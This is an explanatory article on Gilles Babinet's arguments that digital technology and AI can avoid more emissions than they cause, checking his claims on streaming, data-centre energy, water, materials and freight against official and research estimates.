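# Gilles Babinet on the environmental footprint of digital technology and AI

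## Who is Gilles Babinet, and what has he written on technology and the environment?

Gilles Babinet (born in Paris in 1967) is a French entrepreneur and author who argues that digital technology, especially machine learning, can prevent more environmental damage than it causes. From February 2021 to June 2025 he was co-president of the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), which advised the French government on digital matters. He made his environmental case in two essays for the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank close to business, and then in a book, *Green IA* (2024; "IA" is French for "AI"). The main opposing view in France comes from The Shift Project, an energy and climate think tank chaired by the engineer Jean-Marc Jancovici, which wants to limit the growth of digital equipment and uses.

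### Career, offices and interests

Babinet left school at 15, passed the baccalauréat at 20 as an independent candidate, and in 1989 founded his first company, which did building work at height. He went on to found several others, including a design agency, a data-dashboard firm and Musiwave, a mobile-music company that the American firm Openwave bought in 2006. None of these was an energy or climate business. He turned to the environment only after two decades of building companies and a decade of advising governments and large firms on going digital.

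His public career began in April 2011, when he became the first president of the CNNum. He held the post for 14 months, and in 2012 the minister for digital affairs, Fleur Pellerin, made him France's "Digital Champion", a sort of envoy to the European Commission on digital policy. He returned to the council as vice-president in 2018 and became its co-president, alongside the banker Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles, in February 2021. A few weeks later he published the longer of his two essays on the environment, in which he does not mention the council.

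His term ended when the council did. On 12 June 2025 the government announced a successor body for AI and digital technology, with Anne Bouverot and Guillaume Poupard as co-presidents. According to ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum*, Babinet was instead given the job of spreading the "AI Cafés", public discussion meetings that the CNNum had started, across the country. This is his latest public role on record. According to the French AI and Digital Council's page *The AI and Digital Council*, a decree of 4 September 2025 legally established the new body, and its members were appointed on 8 September.

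He has also sat on the national committee on generative AI, which the government set up in September 2023 and which delivered its recommendations in March 2024, the month *Green IA* came out. At HEC Paris, a business school, he teaches third-year undergraduates a course called "Machine Learning & Environment – Innovation and regulation". HEC Paris's page *Gilles Babinet* describes the course's aim as explaining how complicated it is to decarbonise a modern economy, and advocates a "non-Manichean approach" that combines changes in habits with changes in technology. The syllabus covers degrowth, consumerism and techno-solutionism, the belief that inventions alone will solve the problem. His opponents tend to attribute this belief to him.

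Babinet has a stake in whether AI is believed to cut emissions. The publisher's summary of *Green IA* presents him as co-founder of Urbantech Ventures, a venture-capital fund for AI and environmental projects in infrastructure. Such a fund can raise money and find customers more easily if investors and governments believe that AI cuts emissions. His own biography also lists a seat on the board of the foundation of EDF, the state-owned electricity company, though without clear dates. These ties are a reason to ask for outside evidence wherever he estimates how much a digital tool saves, though they don't make his arguments wrong. His link with the Institut Montaigne is looser. He contributed to a report on small and medium-sized companies in 2011 and to several on digital policy from 2013 onward, and the institute now lists him as a former adviser.

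### What a digital footprint consists of

The digital footprint is the energy, water and materials that digital equipment uses, and the emissions it causes, over its whole life. The equipment falls into three groups. Devices include phones, laptops and televisions. Networks are the antennas, cables and routers that carry data between them. Data centres are buildings full of servers that store data and run software, including AI models.

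Each group causes damage at two stages, manufacture and use. Making a phone takes ore, water, factory electricity and freight, and the impact of these is its manufacturing footprint. The phone then draws electricity in use. The resulting emissions depend on the carbon intensity of the country's grid, meaning the grams of CO2 emitted per kilowatt-hour. France gets most of its power from nuclear plants, so charging a phone in Lyon adds little carbon, whereas the factory that made it probably ran on a grid with a good deal of coal. In France, manufacturing devices therefore accounts for more of the carbon total than using them, a fact that shaped the French debate.

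Analysts estimate these combined impacts using life-cycle assessment, which covers a product from the mining of its raw materials to its disposal. Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, used this method in a study with ADEME, the state agency for the ecological transition, and counted several kinds of environmental damage as well as greenhouse gas emissions. ADEME estimates that digital technology accounts for 4.4% of France's carbon footprint and uses 51.5 terawatt-hours of electricity, or 11% of national consumption.

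Digital sobriety, from the French *sobriété numérique*, means deliberately limiting digital equipment and uses. A household that keeps its television for ten years practises sobriety, as does a company that decides it does not need a chatbot. Designing a server to do the same work with less power is efficiency instead. ADEME uses the term for a fairly mild programme. It recommends keeping equipment longer, designing devices and services to need fewer resources, controlling use, running data centres better and publishing what generative AI consumes. Stricter advocates would go further and have society decide which digital services should grow at all.

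The case for sobriety relies on the rebound effect, the extra consumption that follows when efficiency makes a service cheaper or easier to use. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it for coal in 1865. Suppose engineers halve the electricity needed for an hour of online video. If people watch the same amount, consumption falls by 50%. If they watch 50% more, it falls by only 25% (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75), half the expected saving. If they watch three times as much, consumption ends up 50% higher than before. Nobody disputes that the effect exists, but people disagree about its size in particular cases, which is hard to measure because viewing might have grown anyway.

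Digital tools can also prevent emissions elsewhere in the economy, as when route-planning software saves a lorry from making a half-empty journey. Babinet calls these avoided emissions positive externalities, an economist's term for benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Digital technology helps the climate on balance only if the avoided emissions, after subtracting the savings lost to rebound, exceed its footprint. A meter can record a data centre's electricity use, but the emissions avoided by cancelling a lorry journey can only be estimated, by comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Much of the dispute between Babinet and his critics stems from this difference in how well the two quantities can be measured.

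### The French debate of 2020 and 2021

The Shift Project had put digital sobriety on the French agenda with reports in 2018 and 2019, the second on online video. In 2020 the subject became a political quarrel over 5G, the new generation of mobile networks. The Citizens' Convention on Climate, an assembly of 150 people chosen by lot to propose climate measures, had asked for a moratorium on 5G until its effects had been assessed. In September, shortly before the state auctioned the frequencies, about seventy left-wing and green politicians repeated the demand. President Emmanuel Macron responded by mocking those who preferred the "Amish model" and the oil lamp. Some of the opposition concerned health and radio waves. The environmental objection was that 5G would lead people to replace working phones and that faster connections would encourage heavier use, another example of the rebound effect.

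Babinet joined the quarrel over 5G on 26 October 2020 with the first of his two essays, *Environment: What Big Data and Machine Learning Have to Offer*. He thought the quarrel "indicative of a poor understanding of what this technology is", but he gives no figures for the electricity the new networks would use or the phones people would discard. He compares 5G's radio waves with carbon dioxide, since both are invisible and entangled with many other factors, then turns to his main point, that machine learning is good at handling complexity and revealing what people cannot see. This is a thin reply to the opponents of 5G because it changes the subject from what the technology consumes to what data analysis might save.

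Official bodies were meanwhile trying to reconcile the two. Arcep's *Achieving Digital Sustainability* (2020), a progress report of 15 December with eleven proposals, cites the Citizens' Convention for the view that digital technology is crucial to the green transition but must not itself drive up emissions. There was no figure for the footprint that everyone trusted. On 6 August the government had asked ADEME and Arcep to measure it jointly. ADEME and Arcep's *Assessing the digital environmental footprint in France* explains why: the existing studies used inconsistent methods, lacked transparency and covered only part of the footprint, usually carbon. The state's own experts therefore partly agreed with Babinet's complaints about the quality of the numbers.

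### The Senate bill and what became of it

The French Senate acted before that study was ready. A Senate report of June 2020 estimated that digital technology caused about 2% of French greenhouse gas emissions in 2019 and could cause nearly 7% by 2040 if nothing changed. A cross-party bill to reduce the digital environmental footprint followed, and the Senate adopted it on 12 January 2021. Babinet took the bill as the starting point of his second essay, *The Environmental Impact and Potential of Digital Technology*, which the Institut Montaigne published on 24 March 2021.

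He sums up the bill in four aims. The first was to make people and companies aware of the environmental impact of what they do online, and so bring digital sobriety into everyday life. The second was to slow the replacement of devices. The senators proposed penalties for software obsolescence (when an update makes a working machine unusable), stronger measures against products built to fail early, and a VAT rate of 5.5% on repair and reconditioning, compared with the standard French rate of 20%. The third was to improve the design of digital services by requiring websites to meet eco-design rules that keep pages light and undemanding. The state would draw up a common reference system for these rules. The fourth was to use environmental regulation to stop the consumption and emissions of networks and data centres from rising.

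Babinet is friendlier to the bill than his reputation would suggest, calling it "a laudable effort". He criticizes his own industry for not making the environment a priority, probably because it sees itself as the vanguard of modernity and so beyond criticism. He objects to none of the bill's four aims. He supports the second by pointing out that leasing companies and phone subsidies speed up the replacement of equipment, and that slower renewal would bring large gains. He also accepts the rebound effect as a "compelling" idea, though one that is very hard to measure.

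Babinet doubts the evidence behind the alarm. He considers many estimates out of date almost as soon as they appear, because the technology improves so quickly, and he says recent studies overlook the benefits. These objections concern measurement and don't undermine most of the bill. A lower VAT rate for repair shops saves some manufacturing emissions whether the digital share of the total is 2% or 4%. His doubts matter more for the fourth aim, since a government that restricts data centres gives up whatever emissions they would have saved elsewhere, and needs to know roughly how much that is.

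After the National Assembly amended the bill, parliament passed the final text in November 2021. It became law on the 15th of that month as the "loi REEN", from the French for reducing the environmental footprint of digital technology. The law brought digital sobriety into education, but reduced the eco-design obligation for websites to a reference framework that is voluntary for private companies. It also created an observatory, run by ADEME and Arcep, to study the effects of digital technology on the environment. The observatory's remit includes the contribution of digital tools, including AI, to the ecological transition, which comes close to what Babinet had asked for.

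### His texts in order

Gilles Babinet's list of his earlier books begins with *L'Ère numérique* (2014), on the digital age as a new age of humanity. Later books on the list cover big data, the digital transformation of companies and the reform of public policy. Judging by their titles, none is mainly about the environment. His writing on the environment starts with the machine-learning essay of October 2020, in which he argues that algorithms can manage systems too complex for older methods, such as farms, cities and supply chains, and supports a carbon tax with the proceeds returned to households. In the March 2021 essay, he criticises the figures for digital technology's footprint and argues that the benefits should be counted too. The same essay appears on his website as *How to reconcile ecological and digital transition?* (2021), in a different English translation, with a note that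 dates the original to May, while the Institut Montaigne dates it to 24 March.

*Green IA* came out on 27 March 2024. According to the publisher's summary, Babinet goes through the economy sector by sector to show how AI could reduce environmental damage, and he accepts that people will have to consume less, though in a way that improves their lives. As the publisher presents it, this last point sets the book apart from plain technological optimism.

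There is less evidence of his work on the subject after that. On 4 June 2025, eight days before the government announced the end of the CNNum, he appeared before the foreign affairs committee of the National Assembly. The minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 69* (2025), list the book among his publications, but his opening statement was about social networks and disinformation. He began by admitting that he had long been wrong to believe the internet would strengthen democracy. In July 2025 he contributed to a collective report on AI in public services, *Le service public à l'épreuve de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), which Émilie Agnoux and Johan Theuret coordinated.

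Babinet has no known column, hearing or interview from 2025 or 2026 that discusses the electricity demand of AI data centres, so his known position dates from March 2024 at the latest. His opponents have spoken more recently. On 30 November 2026, LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France* reported a warning from The Shift Project that AI data centres in France are reserving so much power that they compete with projects to decarbonise industry.

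## How does he think the footprint should be measured, and is he right?

Roughly half of Babinet's March 2021 essay is about the quality of the figures, but he doesn't propose a method of his own. He argues that analysts neglect how fast equipment improves, where its electricity comes from and how often its owners replace it. He cites video streaming as a case where an estimate was badly wrong.

### What he thinks analysts neglect

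Babinet's main complaint is that estimates become outdated. Processing and storage that cost a million euros in 1995 cost about 15 euros in 2015, and he says energy efficiency has followed this trend "to varying degrees". He compares a Macintosh II, which drew 435 watts with its screen, with a 2016 Samsung phone that draws 12 watts and has 150,000 times as many transistors. Analysts who assume roughly constant efficiency will therefore overstate the energy that the same task needs a few years later.

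He is right about the direction, but the figure of 70,000 describes the fall in price, and energy use per operation has fallen far less. George Kamiya (2020), an analyst at the International Energy Agency (IEA), reported in *Factcheck* that the energy efficiency of computing has doubled every 2.7 years since 2000. At that pace it improves about 170-fold in twenty years. A price that falls so much faster than energy use encourages people to buy far more computing, which strengthens the rebound effect.

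Babinet also considers the carbon intensity of electricity, which he puts at 65 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour in France and nine to eleven times that in China. In the version on his own website, he gives 417 grams for the United States. China's carbon intensity matters for manufacturing because, by his figures, at least 70% of technological equipment comes from there. Unlike many estimates, his account also recognises that Netflix keeps copies of its films in data centres near its viewers, so a film watched in Paris need not run on American electricity.

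Location does matter, and ADEME's estimate of the French footprint rose when it took better account of it. The original ADEME-Arcep study put digital emissions at 17.2 million tonnes for 2020, or 2.5% of the national total, but it covered only data centres on French soil. Brilland, Fangeat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation de l'impact environnemental du numérique en France*, estimated that 53% of French use runs on data centres abroad. Their total for 2022 was 29.5 million tonnes, and most of the increase came from adding those centres rather than from growth. Electricity use rose by 30% between the two studies and emissions by 70%, because the foreign grids burn more coal and gas.

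Babinet could fairly object to one step in that correction. Brilland and colleagues had no data on where French users' requests go, so they applied the worldwide distribution of data centres. This assigned about 40% of the foreign electricity to the Chinese mix, which seems high for French users, especially since companies such as Netflix store content close to them. On the other hand, they left out the growth of generative AI. Their estimate ranges from roughly 15 to 54 million tonnes, or from about half the central figure to nearly double it.

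Babinet says that manufacture accounts for 75% to 95% of the footprint of equipment, with the highest shares for passive items such as optical parts. The updated ADEME figures support this for devices used in France, where manufacture, together with the much smaller impacts of distribution and disposal, makes up 85% of the carbon footprint. For data centres serving French users, it makes up only about 35%, because much of their electricity comes from dirtier grids. Across the whole sector, manufacture accounts for 60% and use for 40%. Devices cause half of the total, data centres 46% and networks 4%, so a policy aimed only at phones and televisions would miss at least half of the footprint.

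### The streaming example

Babinet conflates two figures when he writes that The Shift Project's first report attributed 1% of world CO2 emissions to streaming, that the group later admitted the figure was false, and that newer studies suggest a footprint 22 to 57 times smaller.

In a July 2019 report, The Shift Project estimated that online video had caused more than 300 million tonnes of CO2 in 2018. The 1% figure is based on this total. That October, one of its staff told the news agency AFP that half an hour of video emits 1.6 kilograms, as much as driving more than six kilometres. Efoui Hess and Geist (2020) explain in *Did The Shift Project really overestimate the carbon footprint of online video?* that the journalist had asked for a half-hour figure, and their colleague worked one out on the spot from a spreadsheet built for world totals. The spreadsheet used a speed of 3 megabytes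 per second instead of 3 megabits. A byte is eight bits, so the result was eight times too high. The corrected figure is 0.2 kilograms.

The Shift Project withdrew only the interview figure and stood by the totals in its reports, which it had calculated by another method. The factor Babinet quotes also applies to the interview figure, and nobody had found the 1% to be too high by that much. Efoui Hess and Geist put the gap between the 1.6 kilograms and Kamiya's estimate at 28 to 57 times (not 22), and at 4 to 7 times after correcting the error.

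Even so, the 1% is not well founded. In November 2020, four months before Babinet's essay, Kamiya revised his estimate to 18 grams per half hour, about a ninetieth of the interview figure and an eleventh of the corrected one. He argued that The Shift Project had relied on old assumptions that overstated the energy use of data centres about 35-fold and of networks about 50-fold. He said it had also underestimated the energy use of devices about fourfold, because it assumed that people watch only on phones and laptops, when 70% of Netflix viewing takes place on televisions.

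A rough check also suggests that the figure of 300 million tonnes is too high. At the world average carbon intensity that Kamiya used, it corresponds to about 640 terawatt-hours of electricity. He estimated that all the world's data centres and transmission networks together used about 450. Viewers' devices and the manufacture of equipment could account for part of the difference, but streaming is only one use of those data centres and networks.

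Other researchers have defended the higher total. Simon Fraser University's *Final report, evidence brief, and best practices* (2021) said it could corroborate The Shift Project's figure and put streaming at 1.2% to 1.4% of world greenhouse gas emissions, though it called the research contentious. In France, the broadcasting regulator Arcom (2024) attributed 5.6 million tonnes of emissions to audiovisual uses in 2022, or about 0.8% of the national carbon footprint. Those uses include more than streaming, so the figure doesn't directly support the 1% estimate, but it shows that an activity with a tiny footprint per hour can still add up to the emissions of four million cars.

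The low estimates also have a weakness, because Kamiya derived his data-centre figure from electricity use that Netflix itself had reported. Keilbach (2025), in *(Non)Knowing the Environmental Impact of Video Streaming*, argues that corporate sustainability reporting helps keep streaming's true impact obscure, to the companies' benefit. Babinet was right that the 2019 assumptions were dated, but he misreported the correction in the example he chose.

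### Has efficiency kept up with use?

Total electricity consumption is the amount of use multiplied by electricity per use, and it rises whenever use grows faster than efficiency. Babinet's argument about outdated estimates concerns only electricity per use, so it doesn't show whether the total will rise or fall.

For some years the data supported Babinet's argument. According to the French institute of international relations, Ifri (2025), data centres worldwide used a steady 200 terawatt-hours or so a year until 2019, as better equipment offset soaring demand. Kamiya also found stable use from 2015, while internet traffic tripled, but warned that efficiency might soon fail to keep pace, and it did. The Shift Project rejects the idea of a plateau. Its *Intelligence artificielle, données, calculs* (2026) gives 165 terawatt-hours for 2014 and 420 for 2024, excluding cryptocurrencies. These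 two figures are compatible with stable use before 2019, but most of the growth must then have come afterwards, so Babinet's argument stopped holding for data centres at about the time he published it.

AI has since pushed both factors to extremes. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that the energy needed per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Yet data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and the electricity use of those built for AI rose by 50%. Together, these figures imply that AI centres did around fifteen times as much work, measured in tasks of constant difficulty (1.5 ÷ 0.1 = 15). More people used AI, and many moved from short text answers to video generation and to agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The IEA says such uses can take hundreds or thousands of times more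 energy than a simple text query.

Two forecasts of data centres' electricity use in 2030 differ more in their starting points than in their growth rates. The IEA expects 950 terawatt-hours, about 3% of world electricity, which works out at growth of about 14% a year. In its report on AI and data centres, The Shift Project (2025) warned of up to 1,500 terawatt-hours if current trends continue, with AI's share rising from 15% in 2025 to at least 35%. It describes this as a 2.8-fold increase in seven years, or about 16% a year. Its figures include cryptocurrencies and imply about 535 terawatt-hours already in 2023.

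The two differ more on emissions. The Shift Project expects emissions to reach 920 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year by 2030, rising 9% a year when climate targets require a 5% annual fall. The IEA expects around 350 million tonnes by 2035. Part of the gap again comes from scope, as The Shift Project's study also includes buildings and equipment. The IEA's figure is the better guide to power-station emissions, while The Shift Project's is closer to a full footprint, though as an upper bound.

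Even the current electricity use of data centres is uncertain, as France shows. Three 2026 publications each give a figure for 2024: Arcep's *Enquête annuelle « Pour un numérique soutenable »*; *La consommation d'électricité des data centers en 2024*, by SDES, the environment ministry's statistics office; and *Prospective d'évolution des consommations des centres de données en France*, by de Montenay, Petit and colleagues, consultants working for ADEME.

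| Source | What it covers | Electricity in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Arcep | Nearly 160 centres of 23 larger operators that rent out space | 2.7 TWh |
| SDES | 471 centres that each use more than 1 GWh a year | 4.3 TWh |
| de Montenay and colleagues | All centres, including server rooms in offices | 9.9 TWh |

The figures cover different scopes, so they don't contradict one another, but a minister who quoted the lowest would leave out nearly three-quarters of the highest. Marquet (2026), in *D'invisibles à stratégiques, quelles politiques d'aménagement pour les centres de données ?*, says the French authorities lack the knowledge and tools to estimate this consumption precisely. Global estimates also vary. The Académie des technologies' *Les consommations du numérique en 2030* (2026) puts digital technology at about 6% of world electricity, while Ifri says 9%. Babinet's complaint about unreliable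 numbers is still fair five years later.

The rise in data centres' electricity use is clearer than its level. The centres in Arcep's survey used 2.0 terawatt-hours in 2021 and 2.7 in 2024, even though they became more efficient. On current trends, de Montenay and colleagues expect consumption across France to reach 37 terawatt-hours by 2035, 3.7 times the 2024 level. Including foreign centres that serve French users, the total would be 105. The grid operator RTE projects less for France, at 19 to 28 terawatt-hours in 2035, according to the competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2025).

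This growth adds little carbon as long as it happens in France. At Babinet's figure of 65 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, generating 10 terawatt-hours emits about 0.65 million tonnes, roughly 2% of the French digital footprint. Data centres abroad are the larger climate problem, and his point about the source of electricity explains this much better than his point about efficiency.

### Water and materials

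Babinet's essays deal almost entirely with energy and carbon, which leaves out the water that data centres use. To illustrate how fast data centres improve, he says a recent one with adiabatic cooling can use 40% less energy than its predecessor. Adiabatic cooling evaporates water to cool the air that then cools the servers, so the operator needs less electricity for refrigeration. But the vapour escapes, so the operator has to keep supplying water. Arcep likewise says that adiabatic cooling generally saves energy, above all in hot climates, but uses more water than cooling with outside air alone.

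Operators also cannot repeat the 40% saving. Engineers divide a centre's total electricity use by what its computers use, so a ratio of 1 would mean that no electricity goes to cooling or other overheads. Cutting consumption by 40% through cooling alone means lowering that ratio from, say, 2.0 to 1.2. The average in Arcep's survey was already 1.42 in 2024, so an operator at that level would save only about 30% even by eliminating every overhead. Further gains have to come mostly from the chips and software.

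The centres in Arcep's survey withdrew 575,000 cubic metres of water in 2024, or about 0.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, and nearly all of it was drinking water. The total was 15% lower than in 2023, when renovation work at old sites had inflated it. The volume is small for a whole country, but data centres need the most water for cooling in the hottest weeks, when rivers and groundwater are lowest. The survey also leaves out the water that power stations and chip factories use to supply the centres.

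Material use further weakens the efficiency argument. Brilland and colleagues estimate that France's digital equipment requires 117 million tonnes of materials a year, or 1.7 tonnes per inhabitant. User devices cause 86% of the depletion of minerals and metals, and data centres cause 8.5%. Almost all of this depletion occurs before the equipment is used, so cleaner electricity barely reduces it. A new chip that halves energy use increases depletion if companies scrap working servers to install it. Keeping equipment longer reduces depletion, as Babinet recognises.

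The Université de Bordeaux lists lithium, cobalt and tantalum among the materials needed to make servers and processors, and notes that mining them causes deforestation and pollutes soil and water. Forecasts often leave out the production of this equipment. De Montenay and colleagues, for instance, count neither the resources nor the electricity used to make servers, so their steep projections cover only running data centres.

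### Measuring an AI model

An estimate for an AI model has to cover its training, when developers build it by running huge amounts of data through many chips, and its use, when it answers people's requests. Suppose, for illustration, that an answer takes 1 watt-hour at the chips. With the average overhead in Arcep's survey, the data centre draws 1.42 watt-hours. On Babinet's figures, that electricity causes 0.09 grams of CO2 emissions in France and 0.59 grams in the United States. An analyst then adds a share of the emissions from training, spread over all the answers the model will ever give, and a share of those from making the servers and the building. A full life-cycle assessment also covers water, metals, networks and users' devices.

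Tests suggest that a model's size only partly predicts how much electricity it uses per request. Arcep's *Intelligence artificielle générative* (2026) reports experiments that the regulator ran with PEReN, a state body of digital experts. The largest models always used the most energy, but models of very different sizes sometimes used the same amount, and some frugal models gave answers as relevant as those of large ones. Compressing a model also saved a good deal of energy. These results support Babinet's faith in engineering, at least on energy use per request.

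Outsiders can seldom complete the calculation. Arcep found that 84% of AI models come with no environmental information. One exception is Large 2, an older model from the French company Mistral. The Université de Bordeaux (2026) cites 1.14 grams of CO2 and 5 centilitres of water for a page of text, and perhaps ten times as much for an image or the analysis of a 200-page document.

ADEME complains in *IA generative, comment quantifier les impacts ?* (2026) that AI companies are secretive about their training data, the size of their models, their energy consumption and the data centres they use. The location of a data centre alone can change the estimated emissions enormously. Arcep calculates that Polish electricity was 17.6 times as carbon-intensive as French electricity in 2024. The IEA says there are no comprehensive statistics on how much people use AI, so analysts are unsure how many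 answers to spread the training emissions over.

Babinet blamed poor estimates on analysts who worked with old data. For AI, the main obstacle now is that companies don't release the data. In 2026, Arcep began collecting figures from cloud providers, which rent out computing power, and it plans to publish the first results in spring 2027.

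## Why does he think AI can save more than it costs?

Babinet treats environmental damage as largely a problem of information. The climate, a city and a field of crops each have many interacting parts, and the people who manage them miss most of the connections. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, can handle far more factors than a person can. In *Green IA*, according to the publisher's summary, Babinet argues that AI's great strength is to make trade-offs in such systems at low cost. He covers transport, supply chains, farming, energy, the circular economy (reuse, repair and recycling) and services. He expects AI to help companies waste less energy, maintain their machines better and produce less.

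In the March 2021 essay, Babinet added some economics to the argument about complexity he had made in the machine-learning essay. Widely available information lets people match supply to need and traffic to infrastructure, so fewer lorries and less fertiliser can do the same job. The argument is persuasive where people waste things because they lack information, as when a caretaker heats a classroom that nobody is using. It is less persuasive where they know about the waste but profit from it or are legally required to continue.

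### Farms and buildings

Babinet puts farming at about 20% of greenhouse gas emissions and says traditional methods have reached the limits of human understanding. He gives the example of growing legumes (more likely vegetables, the usual meaning of the French *légumes*), which involves more than a hundred variables. The farmer can't control some of them, such as temperature and humidity. A model trained on past seasons could predict the harvest for each combination of sowing date, watering and fertiliser, and the farmer could choose the combination that gives the same crop with the fewest inputs. Babinet doesn't estimate how much this would save. The 20% covers all farming emissions, and a good part of it comes from cattle digestion, which changing the planting schedule wouldn't affect.

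Babinet says that cities cause 60% of the world's emissions, directly or indirectly, yet people occupy schools only 20% of the time and offices 30%. He seems to count nights, weekends and holidays as idle time, since an office open 50 hours a week is in use for 30% of the hours in a year, and a school open 45 hours a week for 36 weeks is in use for 18%. An ordinary timer can turn down the heating at night. Sharing space, so that a town needs fewer buildings, would save more, but leases and opening hours hinder sharing as much as missing data does.

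Babinet says public renovation programmes struggle because every building is different, and that software could recommend the most suitable work for each one at the lowest cost. He also recommends connected heaters, which go on standby when nobody is home, and calls their efficiency for the price "unbeatable".

The evidence on such controls is mixed. According to the IEA's *AI and climate change*, part of its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, better control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning can save around 10% of energy in buildings that have management systems. Savings in homes are less certain. France Stratégie (2024), a policy institute attached to the prime minister's office, estimated that smart homes could cut French energy use by 20 terawatt-hours and emissions by 4 million tonnes. Under less favourable assumptions, they would add 2 terawatt-hours and 0.1 million tonnes because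 of the equipment's own footprint.

### Did the internet fill Europe's lorries?

Babinet says supply chains cause almost 70% of the footprint of production sectors, and he gives an example of an improvement there that has already happened. In the machine-learning essay, he cites the European Commission for a 14% rise in the filling rate of EU lorries between 2000 and 2017, and adds his own explanation, that the rise "can only be due to information systems, in other words the Internet". Five months later, in the March 2021 essay, he attributes the explanation to the Commission as well. The version on his own website is more cautious about the figure, saying that the rate "would have increased", a French way of reporting a claim without vouching for it.

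He names no document, and no known Commission publication gives both the figure and this cause. Freight data from Eurostat, the Commission's statistical office, are the closest match, but they suggest other causes. In *Average loads, distances and empty running in road freight transport*, Pasi (2007) reported that the average load rose 6.5%, from 12.3 tonnes in 2000 to 13.1 in 2005. Pasi linked the rise to the countries that joined the EU in 2004, whose hauliers may have been benefiting from closer integration and buying better lorries. Most of those countries reported no data in 2000, so the two averages don't cover the same territory.

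The national figures also weaken Babinet's argument. Average loads fell by about a tonne in Finland and Italy over those five years and hardly changed in France, although hauliers in these countries had the internet too. In the Netherlands the average jumped from 7.8 to 11.7 tonnes in a single year, which looks more like a change in counting than a change in logistics. These data can't refute the 14%, because they end in 2005 and measure tonnes per loaded lorry rather than the share of capacity filled. But they make "can only be due to" very hard to defend.

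The European Commission argued in *Improve road haulage rules for industry, drivers and the environment, says Commission* (2016) that removing legal restrictions on the haulage market would let hauliers manage their fleets more efficiently. According to Shankleman's *One fifth of trucks on Europe's roads travel empty*, a Commission study had found that a fifth of lorries on European roads were running empty and recommended making cross-border work easier. Better software can't prevent an empty return trip when the law bars the haulier from picking up a load.

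Later trends don't follow the spread of information systems either. Empty running fell only from 25% to 24% of distance driven between 2007 and 2010, according to a summary of Eurostat data by European Sources Online. Odyssee-Mure's *Unit consumption of road transport of goods* reports that load factors (freight carried per vehicle) have fallen since 2019, although logistics software is unlikely to have got worse in that time.

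Such software could still remove a lot of waste. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, says that up to 25% of lorry journeys in France are empty and perhaps 50% carry only part of a load. It estimates that fuller lorries and better coordination could cut emissions by 18% by 2050.

Even if Babinet's 14% is right and information systems caused it, traffic would still have grown. EU road freight grew by 23.9% over the same years, according to Commission data published by the road-industry federation ERF, so lorries that each carried 14% more would have had to drive about 9% further in total (1.239 ÷ 1.14 = 1.087). They would have driven much further without the improvement, so it did avoid some emissions. The European Environment Agency found a similar pattern for lorries, buses and coaches, according to the Debrecen Sun's *Europe's growing transport demand increases emissions from heavy-duty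 vehicles* (2022). Emissions from these vehicles had risen almost every year since 2014 because demand for freight grew faster than efficiency.

Babinet is more careful about satellite navigation. Fuel use per kilometre has fallen in many countries, and he says connected navigation, which steers drivers around traffic jams, is "probably a major contributing factor", but he cites no study. Carmakers were also building more efficient engines over those years to meet European limits, which would cause the same fall. The IEA thinks better routes and driving can save 5% to 10%, so some effect is plausible.

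Fuel per kilometre also leaves out how far people drive. In *Les impacts environnementaux du numérique* (2025), Gauthier Roussilhe, who specialises in assessing indirect effects, uses a navigation app to show how one tool can have opposite effects. The app shortens a journey, but the driver may then travel more because journeys take less time, or spend the money saved on something else that causes emissions. Roussilhe would count all of these effects before calling the app good for the climate.

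### The net saving

Whether AI helps on balance depends on three quantities:

net saving = avoided emissions × (1 − rebound share) − AI's own footprint

The rebound share is the fraction of the avoided emissions that extra consumption cancels. Suppose AI avoids 100 units of emissions, rebound cancels 30% of them and AI's own footprint is 20 units. The net saving is 100 × 0.7 − 20 = 50. If rebound reaches 80%, only 20 units of avoided emissions remain, the same as the footprint, so the net saving is zero. The smaller a tool's footprint is relative to the emissions it avoids, the more rebound there can be before the net saving reaches zero.

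Babinet doesn't do this calculation in either essay, but his book contains a partial answer to the rebound problem. According to the publisher's summary, the lower consumption he expects would come with deep changes in how people travel, work, house themselves and shop. People who have decided to travel less won't drive further just because their car is more efficient, so the rebound share falls. But some of the saving then comes from changed habits, so not all of it can be credited to AI.

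Babinet cites home working as a benefit of digital technology because it sharply reduced travel during the pandemic, but the carbon saving varies greatly with people's habits. France Stratégie calculated that if 10 million people worked from home one day a week, they would avoid between 1 and 4 million tonnes of CO2 a year, depending on what they did with the day and whether their employers made more flexible use of office space.

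### How much could AI save?

The IEA estimates that companies and households could avoid 1,400 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035 if they widely adopted AI applications that already exist. That is around 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). The savings would come from many modest improvements of the kind Babinet describes. Oil and gas companies find methane leaks sooner with satellite monitoring, operators run power stations closer to their best efficiency, and cement makers gain a little over 2% in energy efficiency by adjusting their fuel mix.

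The IEA leaves out breakthroughs that AI might bring in the next decade, such as new low-carbon materials, so the potential savings could be larger. But it warns that rebound effects could cancel the savings, for instance if driverless cars draw passengers away from public transport.

The saving of 1,400 million tonnes is four times the roughly 350 million tonnes that the IEA expects data centres to emit in 2035 in its central case. Rebound would therefore have to cancel 75% of the saving for AI to bring no net reduction. In RiEnergia, IEA analysts put emissions at up to 500 million tonnes if growth is faster, which lowers the threshold to 64%. Both calculations attribute the emissions of all data centres to AI, including those that run email and online shops, but leave out emissions from making chips and servers.

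Adoption is the weaker point, since the IEA sees "no momentum" that would ensure it. The table shows how the central case changes if savings are proportional to adoption.

| Adoption, compared with the IEA's case | Rebound share | Net saving in 2035, million tonnes of CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0% | 1,050 |
| Full | 30% | 630 |
| Half | 30% | 140 |
| A quarter | 30% | −105 |

With 30% rebound, the world needs a little over a third of the adoption that the IEA assumes to break even. Data centres are already growing, but the signs for adoption so far are not encouraging. The IEA notes that only 2% of the money raised by energy start-ups has gone to companies with an AI focus. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports the agency's more recent finding that energy companies are still adopting AI slowly and in a fragmented way, held back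 by a lack of digital skills, scattered data, cybersecurity worries and weak policy support.

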